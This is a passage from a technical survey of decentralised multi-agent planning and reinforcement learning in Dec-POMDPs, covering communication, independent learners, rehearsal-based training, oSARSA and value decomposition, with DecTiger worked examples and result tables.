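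Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman multiply the two probabilities to get the chance that both agents choose the best joint action. In this example that gives 0.745² = 0.555, which is too low. Both events happen exactly when the partner heard left, so the true probability is 0.745. Multiplication is correct only if the events are independent, and in general both depend on the same unseen data.

They tested the method on two simulated agents looking for fires on a 4 × 4 grid. The reward measures how certain the agents are about where the fires are, so values closer to zero are better. The table shows averages over 75 runs, with the reward calculated from both agents' data:

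| Method | Inconsistent choices | Communication | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 50% | 0% | −7.57 |
| Earlier method that checks only for agreement | 25% | 12.5% | −7.55 |
| New method | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 |
| New method, communicating more readily | 25% | 62.5% | −7.42 |
| All data shared | 0% | 100% | −7.44 |

The new method is useful because it halves the number of inconsistent choices with little communication. The differences in reward are much less certain, because the margins reported for the average rewards are about ±0.4 to ±0.5. Even with the new method, the agents disagreed in a quarter of cases, which could be dangerous for vehicles that might collide.

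The amount of computation depends on how much the agents have not shared. If each DecTiger agent had heard ten sounds that it had not shared, an agent that considered every combination of both agents' sounds would have to work through 2^20, or about a million. Frequent communication therefore makes planning easier as well as improving the agents' information.

### Contact that depends on what the agents do

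In many missions, whether agents can communicate depends on where they are and what they are doing. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, extend the Dec-POMDP to cover this by adding the probability that each agent will be in contact, given the state and the joint action. In their semi-decentralised model, agents in contact pool their histories on a shared blackboard and follow a joint policy based on it, while agents out of contact follow policies based on their own memories.

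A Dec-POMDP is the special case in which the agents never communicate. At the opposite extreme, they share all their information at every step. The general problem is still NEXP-complete. Al-Husseini and colleagues solve it with an exact A* search, which guarantees an optimal policy if the model is correct, including its communication probabilities. But a single program runs this search before the mission, so the agents share information while acting but don't divide the planning among themselves.

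Their version of DecTiger gives the agents a 75% chance of exchanging histories whenever both listen. The next table compares optimal values for several problems:

| Problem | Horizon | No sharing | Contact in some situations | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecTiger | 8 | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 |
| DecTiger | 10 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 60.5 |
| Box pushing | 5 | 107.7 | 109.1 | 109.1 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
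| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

The appendix gives DecTiger's listening accuracy as 75%, but the values without sharing match those that other researchers found with the standard 85%.

In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a boat must meet to collect a patient and meet again at a hospital. They can communicate only in certain situations where one has arrived and the other is a square away. This still achieves 96% of the value of full sharing, because each needs to know about the other mainly when they are about to meet. In the firefighting problem, the agents can communicate only when they are at the same house, and doing so gains them nothing.

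Where agents are able to communicate can matter as much as whether they can communicate at all. In a problem with two Mars rovers at horizon 5, the team earns 13.27 without sharing. Letting the rovers communicate near the sites where they must drill together raises this to 14.39, the same as full sharing, while letting them communicate near the sites that one rover can survey alone leaves it at 13.27.

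Occasional contact can also make planning faster. When the agents pool their histories, they have a common belief again, and the planner can treat them as a single agent until they lose contact. At horizon 10, finding the optimal DecTiger policy took 271 seconds without this pooling and less than a second with it.

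## The case for agents that learn their own policies without the model

Central and divided planning both start from a full model, which Banerjee and colleagues argue is often unavailable. Researchers can define every probability in a benchmark, but doing the same for a real task may be difficult and tedious.

The agents could try to estimate the model from experience and then plan with it. This is hard for a single agent in a POMDP because the agent never sees the state. It is harder in a Dec-POMDP because each agent also cannot see its partner.

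Banerjee and colleagues propose that each agent instead learn its own policy by trial and error. This divides the work among the agents, because no program has to choose policies for the whole team. It also saves memory. Most planners keep many candidate policies at once, whereas a learner stores only enough information to construct one, although the size of that policy still grows exponentially with the horizon.

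The agents can do without the model's probabilities, but they still need several things:

- **A simulator**, or a real environment that they can restart many thousands of times.
- **The team's reward after each step.** Banerjee and colleagues consider it reasonable to reveal rewards during training, as long as the finished policies don't depend on them.
- **The size of the problem and the largest reward.** The agents use these to calculate how long to learn. If a user sets that length by hand, they don't need the number of states or the largest reward.
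- **A signal for whose turn it is to learn.** In a follow-up paper, Banerjee (2013), in *Pruning for Monte Carlo Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized POMDPs*, suggests that a third party could give this signal during training and then withdraw.

The last requirement excludes some teams. Amato notes that turn-taking is unsuitable for agents that have to learn without any coordination.

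### Learning at the same time

The simplest approach needs no turns. Each agent runs Q-learning, a standard method for a single learner, and treats its partner as part of the environment. It keeps a table of values Q(h, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a after local history h. After each step, it receives a reward r and an observation that extends its history to h′, and it updates the table:

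Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + η · [ r + max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ],

where the maximum is over its next actions a′ and η is a small learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes tries another.

This works for a lone agent because the environment's probabilities stay the same. When two agents learn at once, each keeps changing the other's environment. Suppose a DecTiger agent has heard the tiger on the left twice and has one step remaining. Opening the right-hand door is worth 5.7 if its partner always listens, 11.1 if its partner opens a door after two matching sounds, and −100 if its partner always opens the left door. The agent's table entry for opening that door is an average over the partner's behaviour at each update. If the partner changes its policy and the learning rate is 0.001, the old estimate still makes up 37% of the entry after 1,000 further updates,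 and by then the partner may have changed its policy again.

The agents can oscillate, each responding to a policy the other has already abandoned. Amato reports that the conditions under which Q-learning converges for several agents are still unknown.

Some variants make the agents optimistic, on the theory that many bad results are due to a partner's exploration, but these methods can't easily distinguish a partner's mistake from bad luck. Distributed Q-learning never lowers a value. If both agents in DecTiger open the right-hand door without listening, they earn 20 half the time, so each would record a value of at least 20 for an action that is worth −15. Hysteretic Q-learning does lower values, but more slowly than it raises them. If it lowers them at a tenth of the speed, the estimate for the same gamble settles at about 13.6, which is still much too high.

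### Taking turns with a stopping rule

The algorithm of Banerjee and colleagues, MCQ-alt (short for "Monte Carlo Q alternating"), avoids the moving target by letting only one agent learn at a time. It is a learning counterpart of JESP, in which agents with a full model take turns computing best responses. One agent follows a fixed policy while the other learns as follows:

1. At each history it reaches, the learner takes the action it has tried least often there.
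2. It records the average reward R̂(h, a) for each history and action, and the frequency Ĥ(h, a, h′) with which each next history follows.
3. Once it has tried every action N times after a history that leads to the last step, it marks that history as "known". The value of each action there is its average reward.
4. It marks a shorter history as known once all the continuations it has encountered are known. The value of an action is then Q(h, a) = R̂(h, a) + Σ Ĥ(h, a, h′) · max Q(h′, a′), where the sum covers the possible next histories.
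5. When the empty history at the start becomes known, the learner fixes its policy, choosing the action with the highest value after each history. It then signals to its partner to start learning.

Suppose a DecTiger agent learns at horizon 3 while its partner always listens. If its estimates are accurate, it finds that opening the right-hand door after two sounds from the left is worth 5.7, and that the best action after two different sounds is to listen, which is worth −2. Listening again after one sound is therefore worth −2 + 0.745 × 5.7 − 0.255 × 2, or about 1.7. The first listen adds another −2, so the whole policy is worth −0.28. This is the same best response that JESP computes from the model.

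The agent never works out how accurate the sounds are or what its partner does. Its averages combine the environment's probabilities with the partner's policy, which makes them easier to learn than the full model, but they become outdated once the partner changes its policy.

Turn-taking also requires a definite end to each turn. Banerjee points out that neither ordinary Q-learning nor UCT, a popular tree-search method, has one. When he added a stopping rule to UCT, preliminary experiments gave no usable results.

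### How many tries the guarantee requires

Banerjee and colleagues calculate an N large enough that the learner's estimate of the value of its best response is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

First, they work out how errors accumulate. If every average reward is within ε₂ of its true value and every frequency is within ε₁, the error at the start is at most

T·ε₂ + (T − 1)·|O|·Rmax·ε₁,

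where Rmax is the largest size of any reward. To keep the total below ε, it is enough for each of the two terms to be at most ε/2. For DecTiger at horizon 3 with ε = 1, the average rewards must be accurate to within 1/6 and the frequencies to within about 0.0012.

Second, all the estimates must be accurate at once. The number of pairs of a history and an action, counting histories of every length, is at most

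β = |A| · ((|A||O|)^T − 1) / (|A||O| − 1),

which is 129 for DecTiger at horizon 3. Each pair has one average reward and up to |O| frequencies, so the permitted probability of failure δ has to be divided among them.

Third, they count the hidden situations behind each estimate. When the learner takes an action after a particular history, the reward also depends on the state and on what its partner has seen. After two steps of DecTiger, for example, there are two possible positions of the tiger and four possible pairs of sounds for the partner, which makes eight combinations. The number of partner histories doubles with each further step. The proof treats each combination as a separate source of samples and requires enough tries to cover them all, so N grows exponentially with the horizon. The result is

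N = max(|S|²|O|^(T−1), 4/ρ) · (4·Rmax·T·|S|)² · |O|^(T+1) / ε² · ln(16·|S|²·|O|^T·β / δ),

where ρ is the probability of the rarest hidden combination, given the learner's history.

The learner must try each of the |O|^(T−1)·|A|^T pairs at the last step N times. Ignoring ρ, N grows in proportion to T³|O|^(2T), so the number of episodes is of order

T³ · |A|^T · |O|^(3T−1).

For DecTiger at horizon 3, with an error of 1 and 95% confidence, Rmax is 101 and the first term in the maximum is 16. Using that term gives an N of about 2 × 10^10. There are 108 pairs at the last step, so the agent needs at least 2 × 10^12 episodes. The next table shows how quickly the requirement grows:

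| Horizon | Pairs at the last step | N from the formula | Minimum episodes per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108 | 2.1 × 10^10 | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| 4 | 648 | 1.8 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 3,888 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 5.0 × 10^15 |

Even these figures are too low for the formal guarantee. Banerjee and colleagues leave out ρ because agents may not know it and it did not appear to dominate in their experiments. But if a DecTiger agent has heard the tiger on the left twice, the probability that the tiger is on the right and the other agent has also heard it on the left twice is only about 0.0007. The second term in the maximum then rises from 16 to about 5,900, which makes the requirement at horizon 3 almost 370 times larger.

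However, the proof uses far more samples than necessary. While the partner's policy is fixed, the rewards for the same action after the same history are independent draws from a single distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, bounds the error of their average in a way that depends only on the number of draws and the range of the rewards, not on the number of hidden combinations. With the same accuracy requirements for DecTiger at horizon 3, N is about 7 million, which means about 700 million episodes. N then grows only polynomially with the horizon, although the number of histories still grows exponentially.

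### What the agents learned in practice

Banerjee and colleagues tested MCQ-alt with values of N from 10 to 1,000. Each of the two agents learned once, and the results are averages over 50 runs. They measured relative error, the difference between the learned policy's value and the optimum, divided by the size of the optimum.

In DecTiger, the agents found an optimal joint policy at horizon 3 with N = 200, which takes at least 21,600 episodes per turn. The actual number is somewhat higher because an agent can't choose what it hears. For example, if its partner always listens, an agent that listens twice hears left and then right in only 12.75% of episodes. At horizon 4, the agents found an optimal joint policy with N = 1,000, which takes at least 648,000 episodes per turn. At horizon 5, the average error stayed above zero for every value of N tested.

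The agents succeeded at horizon 3 with about a hundred million times fewer episodes than the formula requires. Part of the difference comes from the loose proof, but the agents also had an easier task, since they only needed to find the best action after each history, while the guarantee requires knowing its value to within one point. After two matching sounds, with a partner that always listens, the agent has to distinguish an average reward of 5.7 for opening the door the sounds indicate from −2 for listening. Opening that door usually yields 9 and occasionally −101, so an average of 200 tries is typically off by about 1.3. That error is far too large for the guarantee but easily small enough to choose the right action.

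For a fixed N, the DecTiger error increased with the horizon, so the agents needed more tries per pair for longer horizons. But the increase from 200 to 1,000 was much smaller than the formula suggests.

For the recycling robots, by contrast, the error fell as the horizon grew with N fixed. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this partly to histories that can never occur, which made up 28% of all histories at horizon 3 and 48% at horizon 5. The total number of episodes also increased with the horizon, even with N fixed. However, the robots almost always settled on a local optimum, so their average error never reached zero. More samples could not have fixed this, since JESP can settle on a local optimum even with a full model.

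With the same number of episodes, concurrent Q-learning solved DecTiger at horizon 3 only when that number corresponded to N = 1,000, and it did not solve it at horizon 4.

### Choosing the first policy

The first agent to learn needs a partner with some policy to respond to. Banerjee and colleagues found that a random policy led to unpredictably poor results. They instead had the agents first solve a simpler problem in which they ignore their observations, so that a joint policy is just a fixed sequence of joint actions. Kraemer and Banerjee describe this method in more detail in *Informed Initial Policies for Learning in Finite Horizon Dec-POMDPs*.

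In DecTiger, the best such sequence is to listen at every step. This policy is poor, with relative errors of 2.16, 2.67 and 2.42 at horizons 3, 4 and 5, but an agent can learn well from a partner that follows it. Starting from this policy, JESP reaches the optimum at horizon 3, and so can agents that learn their best responses accurately.

The agents can learn this sequence without a model by running concurrent Q-learning over their own past actions. Kraemer and Banerjee also suggest that the agents announce their action sets and the random seeds they use for exploration. Each can then work out what the others are doing and learn values for joint actions directly. This method doesn't work once observations matter, because they come from the environment and no agent can reconstruct another's.

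Kraemer and Banerjee compared several ways of learning with ordinary Q-learning updates. The table shows average relative errors in DecTiger over 50 runs, after about 30 million episodes in total:

| Method | Horizon 3 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, informed first policy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.029 |
| Learning at once, informed starting values | 0.053 | 0.278 | 0.275 |
| Learning at once | 0.157 | 0.356 | 0.359 |
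| Taking turns, first partner acts at random | 1.054 | 1.320 | 1.201 |
| Taking turns, first partner has a random fixed policy | 5.863 | 7.990 | 5.821 |

More experience did not solve the problem for agents that learned simultaneously. At horizon 3, their error was 0.104 after about 550,000 episodes and 0.157 after 30 million.

Taking turns was not enough either, though the small number of turns partly explains one poor result, an error of 1.054 at horizon 3, which corresponds to a value of −0.28. When its partner acts at random, the first agent to learn does best to listen at every step. The second then learns to open a door after two matching sounds. The experiment stopped there because each agent had only one turn. A third turn would have let the first agent respond, and with accurate learning the team would have reached a value of 5.19.

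The informed policy was also less helpful when experience was scarce. In the Mars rovers problem at horizon 4, agents that took turns learning had an average error of 0.55 after about 220,000 episodes, compared with 0.45 for agents that learned at the same time. After about 690 million episodes, the error was 0.07 for agents that took turns and 0.30 for those that learned at the same time.

### Dropping unpromising actions early

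MCQ-alt tries obviously bad actions as often as good ones. Banerjee's 2013 version lets the learner drop some of the bad ones early. It divides the N tries into T + 1 equal passes. With N = 200 and horizon 3, each remaining pair at the last step has 50 tries after the first pass, 100 after the second, and so on.

During the first pass, the learner can drop actions only at the last step. In the second it can also drop actions at the step before, and by the third it can drop first actions, along with everything that might follow them. The learner drops an action if the action's estimated value is below that of the best alternative by more than a threshold. This threshold falls with each pass as the estimates become more reliable. Banerjee chose the thresholds so that the learner keeps the same guarantee on error and confidence as before.

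The savings varied with the benchmark, the horizon and N:

| Benchmark | Horizons tested | Episodes saved |
|---|---|---|
| DecTiger | 3 to 5 | 31% to 84% |
| Recycling robots | 3 to 5 | 70% to 91% |
| Box pushing | 2 to 4 | 65% to 78% |
| Mars rovers | 2 to 4 | 22% to 61% |

The agents also found better policies in DecTiger at horizons 4 and 5 and in box pushing at horizon 4, because they concentrated on promising actions. In box pushing at horizons 2 and 3, both versions found optimal policies.

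These savings are useful, but they don't change how the problem grows. The largest saving in DecTiger reduced the number of episodes about sixfold, and adding one step to the horizon multiplies the number of pairs at the last step by six.

### Policies that do not grow with the horizon

In *Monte-Carlo Expectation Maximization for Decentralized POMDPs* (2013), Wu, Zilberstein and Jennings objected that learning a value for every history is unsuitable for long or infinite horizons. At horizon 10, a DecTiger agent could need values for about 36 million history-action pairs.

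They instead give each agent a finite-state controller, a small set of memory nodes. Each node has a probability for every action, and each pair of a node and an observation has a probability for every next node. A DecTiger agent with three nodes has only 30 probabilities to learn, including those for its starting node, however long it acts.

To learn these probabilities, the method rescales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treats each one as the probability of a success. In DecTiger, both agents opening the treasure door scores 1, both listening scores 0.82, and opening different doors scores 0.008. The method then looks for the controllers that make success most likely by repeating these steps:

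1. Run the current controllers many times in a simulator, and record every agent's nodes, actions and observations along with the team's reward.
2. Weight the choices leading up to each reward by its rescaled value, with less weight for later rewards.
3. Set the new probability of each choice to its share of the total weight among the alternatives.

This is a sampled version of expectation maximisation, a general statistical method. With enough samples it converges to a local optimum, so Wu and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points and kept the best result. They compared it with an earlier version that calculates the weights from a full model. Both used three nodes per agent and an infinite horizon, with each step's reward counting for 10% less than the one before:

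| Benchmark | Value from samples | Value from the full model | Time from samples | Time from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 9.75 | 9.05 | 17 s | under 1 s |
| DecTiger | −10.86 | −19.99 | 18 s | under 1 s |
| Recycling robots | 59.45 | 62.17 | 18 s | 5 s |
| Meeting on a grid | 7.34 | 7.42 | 26 s | 42 s |
| Box pushing | 59.76 | 39.83 | 32 s | 1,320 s |
| Mars rovers | 7.65 | 9.96 | 187 s | 9,450 s |

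Sampling was much faster on the largest problems because the program doesn't have to consider every state. But a method can beat the one it is compared with and still achieve a low value. Always listening in DecTiger is worth −20 under these rules, so the version with the full model had learned almost nothing. The sampled version did better, but it fell short of the roughly 13.4 that both agents would earn by repeating the optimal three-step tree forever. That plan needs more than three nodes, so the small controllers explain part of the shortfall.

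The experiments also relied partly on a model. To explore, the agents sometimes followed a policy for the fully observable version of the problem. Wu and colleagues had computed this policy with value iteration, which uses the transition and reward functions, and they credit its guidance for some of the results that beat the full-model version.

The same issue affects the most impressive demonstration, a grid of traffic lights with up to 2,500 agents. The method reached a stable solution in fewer than 20 rounds, and its policies did as well as a hand-coded policy that used the whole state. But the agents had used that hand-coded policy to explore, and without this guidance and the improved sampling, the method made no progress on the largest grid. The result shows that agents with small memories can learn to reproduce good coordinated behaviour from samples, but not that they can discover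 it themselves. Also, a single program did the learning, using data from every agent, so the method addresses the memory problem without dividing the work among the agents.

### Independent learning today

Current independent learners mostly use neural networks, which can generalise between similar histories instead of storing a separate value for each. Many of them adjust the policy directly by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the expected reward fastest. For agent i with policy parameters ψᵢ, this direction is

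E[ Σ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) · G ],

where the sum covers the steps of an episode, the gradient ∇ is with respect to ψᵢ, and G is the team's total reward from that step onwards. The agent can estimate this from its own history, its own actions and the shared reward. Amato explains that if all the agents update at the same time on the same episodes, their separate steps add up to one step along the gradient for the whole team. They then converge to a local optimum under mild conditions, which is a stronger guarantee than concurrent Q-learning has.

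Independent PPO (IPPO) is a widely used method of this kind. Each agent runs proximal policy optimisation, a single-agent algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Amato notes that standard versions of IPPO let all the agents share one network during training, which is a form of centralisation, although versions with separate networks can also perform well.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes independent learning as workable for simple cooperative tasks but prone to instability in complex ones. Recent comparisons with CTDE show a smaller disadvantage than that description suggests. They usually compare IPPO with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), whose critic has access to central information during training. In the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), both methods do well in most scenarios, and IPPO beats MAPPO in three of them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning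 for V2X Resource Allocation* (2026), which tests the methods on radio links between vehicles, finds that central critics consistently help when agents have only partial information, but that the advantage is small for PPO.

Good results on popular benchmarks don't prove that independent learners can handle the difficulties of a Dec-POMDP. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO agents on 37 scenarios without sharing networks, and compared agents that had a memory with agents that reacted only to their latest observation. Memory significantly improved the results in only 16 scenarios (43%). In DecTiger at horizon 3, by contrast, agents that remember only their latest sound can do no better than always listening, which scores −6, while agents that remember every sound can score 5.19.

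The 43% may understate the share of scenarios where memory can help. In the card game Hanabi, where players can see everyone's cards but their own, memory gave no significant advantage, which Tessera and colleagues attribute to the agents' failure to use it well. Their test measures what these particular algorithms learned, so a better algorithm might benefit from memory in scenarios where these did not.

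*Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) combines independent learning with world models, which predict how an environment will behave. Agents that use them don't need to be given the probabilities in advance, but they must learn a substitute from experience.

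## The case for training with information that agents will later lack

Independent learners train under the same restrictions they will face when they act. Kraemer and Banerjee (2013), in *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcment Learning of Decentralized Plans*, argue that this often makes learning unnecessarily hard. Rescue robots may lose radio contact under rubble, but while training in a simulator they can have access to all the information in it. Robots can also practise in a laboratory where a computer with an overhead camera sends each robot the others' positions and most recent actions.

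The paper compares training with extra information to a theatre rehearsal, where actors can use a prompter they won't have on stage. The finished policies must still map local histories to actions, so the agents have to learn not to depend on the extra information.

The extra information also makes the model much easier to estimate. A DecTiger agent that knows where the tiger is can count how often it hears the tiger on the correct side. After listening 1,000 times, its estimate of the true accuracy, 85%, would typically be off by about one percentage point.

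### Rehearsal in two stages

Kraemer and Banerjee call their algorithm Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal (RLaR). Each agent runs its own copy, and all the agents learn at the same time. After every step, an outside observer tells each agent the hidden state and the other agents' last actions, but not what the others observed. With two agents, agent 1 learns as follows:

1. Throughout training, it estimates the transition and reward functions, the initial state distribution and the probabilities of its own observations.
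2. In the first stage, it learns a policy for the fully observable problem. The value of a joint action a in state s at step t is Q(s, t, a) = R̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, t + 1, a′), where R̂ and P̂ are its estimates and the sum covers all next states.
3. In the second stage, it learns a value for each combination of state, local history and joint action, starting from the first-stage values. The update is Q(s, h₁, a) = R̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(o₁ | s, a) · max Q(h₁′, a₁′), where the sum covers its own possible observations and h₁′ is its extended history.
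4. It averages out the hidden parts to get values that depend only on its local history:

Q(h₁, a₁) = Σ P(s, a₂ | h₁) · Q(s, h₁, ⟨a₁, a₂⟩),

where the sum covers all states and all of its partner's actions.

In DecTiger, the first stage teaches the agents to open the treasure door at every step. They can't use that policy when the tiger is hidden, but they learn from it which joint action to aim for. In the second stage, the reward for the current step depends on the true state, while the value of later steps is calculated as if the agent will have only its local history. The agent therefore doesn't expect rewards that it could earn only with the observer's help.

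Suppose a DecTiger agent has heard the tiger on the left twice, has one step left, and has a partner that follows the optimal three-step tree. The last formula weights the six combinations of tiger position and partner action by their probabilities, which gives a value of 11.1 for opening the right-hand door. JESP computes the same value from the full model. The rehearsing agent instead estimates the probabilities. It uses its estimated model to update its belief about the state, and it learns how its partner tends to act by counting the partner's actions after each combination of state and history.

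Kraemer and Banerjee also give the agents a reason to seek information. Because an agent will eventually have to predict the state and its partner's action, it sometimes chooses the action that should make this prediction most certain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy

−Σ P(s, a₂ | h₁, a₁, o₁) · log P(s, a₂ | h₁, a₁, o₁),

averaged over the observations that might follow. If a DecTiger agent's partner always listens, the entropy at the start is 1 bit. Listening lowers it to 0.61 bits, and opening a door leaves it at 1. The formula in the paper selects the action with the highest expected entropy, which would be the least informative one. This must be a slip, because the stated purpose is to gain information.

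### How well rehearsal worked

Kraemer and Banerjee tested the algorithm on DecTiger, recycling robots, box pushing, meeting on a small grid and a new problem about aligning robots. They ran it 20 times for each problem and horizon, with 100,000 episodes per run. The first stage took 5,000 of these episodes, or 10,000 for box pushing. In the second stage, the agents used the information-seeking rule with probability 0.25.

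The relative error of the learned policies fell below 0.1 within 20,000 episodes in every case except the robot-alignment problem at horizons 3 and 5. Concurrent Q-learning without the extra information did much worse on every problem.

By comparison, MCQ-alt, in which agents take turns learning from local information, needed at least 648,000 episodes per turn to find an optimal policy for DecTiger at horizon 4. An error below 0.1 is a weaker standard than optimality, but the reduction in episodes is still large.

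The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra information itself, because the rehearsing agents also had a different exploration rule and better starting values than the Q-learners. Both depend on the extra information, but the paper doesn't test them separately.

In a journal version, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a rehearsal for decentralized planning*, Kraemer and Banerjee (2016) prove that the algorithm converges in probability under certain conditions. They also report that it finds better policies on most problems and horizons than another solver that needs no model, although their way of representing policies scales less well.

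In *Learning to Act in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Dibangoye and Buffet (2018) object that this guarantee covers only problems with a single optimal joint policy. Two of the five test problems, robot alignment and meeting on a grid, have several optimal joint policies, so the guarantee does not cover them.

### A problem that is easy to plan and hard to learn

In the robot-alignment problem, two robots must turn until they face each other, and both must know that they have succeeded. One robot has two possible headings and the other has four. This gives eight states, and the robots are aligned in only one. At each step, a robot can turn left, send an infrared signal, do nothing or declare that the task is done.

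A robot receives a signal only if the two robots are aligned and only the other one is sending. If both send at once, the signals interfere and neither robot receives anything. The team earns 100 if both robots declare success while aligned, and loses 100 if they declare it in any other state or if only one robot declares it. The team loses 1 for every other action.

A planner with the full model can solve this easily, because turning and signalling always work as expected and there are few states. A learner has to find the right sequence of actions by trial and error. To be sure of success, one robot must signal while the other waits, then they must swap roles, and then both must declare success. If the robots start out aligned and act at random for three steps, they complete this sequence in about 1 of 2,048 episodes. Until they do, their rewards give them no reason to signal, and most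 of their attempts to declare success bring a penalty.

DecTiger is easier to learn because both agents gather information with the same action. Listening is also the safest choice when they are unsure, so the immediate rewards already encourage it.

In the first stage of rehearsal, the robots learn that declaring success while aligned is worthwhile. But they can see the state during that stage, so they don't need to signal and must discover the signalling sequence later. The information-seeking rule gives neither robot a reason to send a signal, because only the other robot can receive it and the sender learns nothing from it. This may partly explain why many runs failed to find an optimal policy.

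### Replacing the state with an estimate

A simpler approach is to train a policy that uses the full state and then give the agents an estimate of it when they act. Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief*, first train agents to imitate a central controller that observes everything. They then train a neural network to estimate the team's state from the behaviour of one outside actor, such as the prey the team is chasing. All the agents watch the same actor, so their estimates tend to agree.

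The table shows how often teams succeeded in 1,000 episodes. The baseline is a standard method in which agents watch different parts of the scene and predict the rest with a model:

| Task | Full state | All watch the same actor | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing prey | 100% | 92% | 13% |
| Keeping a football | 67% | 37% | 0% |
| Protecting drones | 99% | 75% | 10% |
| Managing fires | 99% | 71% | 49% |
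| Coordinating in a market | 98% | 98% | 38% |

The network works well when the outside actor's behaviour reveals enough about the team, although the tests used actors with fixed policies. This approach would fail in DecTiger because a policy trained with the tiger's position visible opens a door at every step and never listens, so the agents would have no information for estimating that position. Rehearsal avoids this because its second stage works out the value of each action to an agent with only its local history.

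### One learner for the whole team

RLaR agents share information during training, but each still learns its own policy. Dibangoye and Buffet instead use one program that learns for the whole team, based on the occupancy states that central planners use. Their algorithm, oSARSA, is the original version of the one that Peralez and colleagues later ran with a full model. It can learn from samples:

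1. The program chooses a joint decision rule for each step. Usually this is the best rule according to its current value estimates, but it sometimes tries a random one.
2. The agents follow these rules for many episodes, and the program estimates the occupancy state at each step by counting outcomes.
3. It adopts the new rules if their average reward is clearly higher than the best so far, after allowing for sampling error.
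4. It updates its value estimates from the recorded rewards and starts again.

As in the later version, the program stores only one linear function per step, which is enough to represent the value of one fixed sequence of decision rules.

Dibangoye and Buffet prove that the algorithm converges to a near-optimal joint policy if it tries every reachable combination of occupancy state and decision rule infinitely often and estimates the occupancy states and rewards accurately. They concede that the accuracy condition holds only when the model is available. With samples alone, the algorithm has to rely on error margins. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) still knew of no model-free method that guarantees a global optimum for Dec-POMDPs.

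The next table compares results for DecTiger. The policy-gradient agents each follow the gradient on their own, and a dash means that the program ran out of time or memory:

| Horizon | Policy gradient | Rehearsal | oSARSA | Planner with full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.19 | 5.19 | 5.19 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.46 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 6.65 | 6.99 | 7.02 |
| 6 | 0.3 | – | 2.34 | 10.38 |
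| 7 | −1.7 | – | 2.25 | 9.99 |

oSARSA is nearly optimal up to horizon 5 and then falls far behind the planner. Its memory of the last three observations can't be the reason at horizon 6, where the agents can earn 10.38 by following the optimal three-step tree twice. That policy uses only the last two sounds. Dibangoye and Buffet explain that on the hardest problems the program reached its limit of five hours or 100,000 episodes before it converged.

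It did much better on box pushing, reaching 218.4 at horizon 10, compared with 223.7 for the planner and 54.7 for the policy-gradient agents. A single learner can therefore come close to a planner over longer horizons, but not on every problem.

### Splitting a joint value into individual ones

Rehearsal and oSARSA are both forms of CTDE. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined this term, and applies it to any method in which learning uses information or coordination that the agents will lack when they act. By this definition, even MCQ-alt is a CTDE method, because its agents coordinate whose turn it is to learn.

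One large family of CTDE methods learns a joint value function Q(h, a) for the team's joint history and joint action, and builds it from a separate function Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each agent. After training, each agent keeps only its own function and takes the action with the highest value. The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the individual functions together:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

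Each agent can then maximise its own term, and the resulting actions also maximise the sum. With ten agents and five actions each, the program compares 50 values instead of almost 10 million, one for each joint action.

QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function, which a neural network learns. The only restriction is that the function must be monotonic, meaning that raising any agent's individual value can never lower the joint value. QMIX ensures this by allowing no negative weights in the network that combines the individual values. This network can also use the true state during training, because the agents don't need the network afterwards.

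The monotonicity condition requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever the other agents do. DecTiger violates this condition even when the tiger's position is known, because when one agent opens a door, the other does best to open the same door, whichever one that is.

An inaccurate joint value can still lead to the right action. If VDN learned from random play with the tiger known to be on the left, its best fit would give a value of −1.1, instead of 20, for both agents opening the right-hand door. This is still higher than its value for any other joint action, so the agents would choose correctly.

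More recent methods are designed to satisfy only this weaker property, known as Individual-Global-Max (IGM), which requires the agents' individually best actions to form the best joint action. QPLEX can in principle represent every joint value function with this property. Amato points out that common implementations lose some of this generality because their combining weights depend on the state instead of the joint history.

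Even IGM is too strict a condition when the tiger's location is hidden. When each agent has heard one sound and one step remains, the joint action with the highest value depends on whether the two sounds agree. Neither agent knows what the other heard, so no individual value function can select the right action in both cases, and the method can only learn an approximation.

### Central critics

The other large family of methods uses a critic to train a separate policy for each agent. Independent policy-gradient agents can use the total reward they received, which varies greatly between episodes. A critic replaces this total with an estimate of the team's expected reward, which may draw on all the agents' histories, their actions and even the true state.

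Two methods from 2017, MADDPG and COMA, made central critics popular. COMA also tries to work out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. It compares the value of the agent's action with the average value of its alternatives, while keeping its partners' actions fixed:

Aᵢ = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) · Q(h, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

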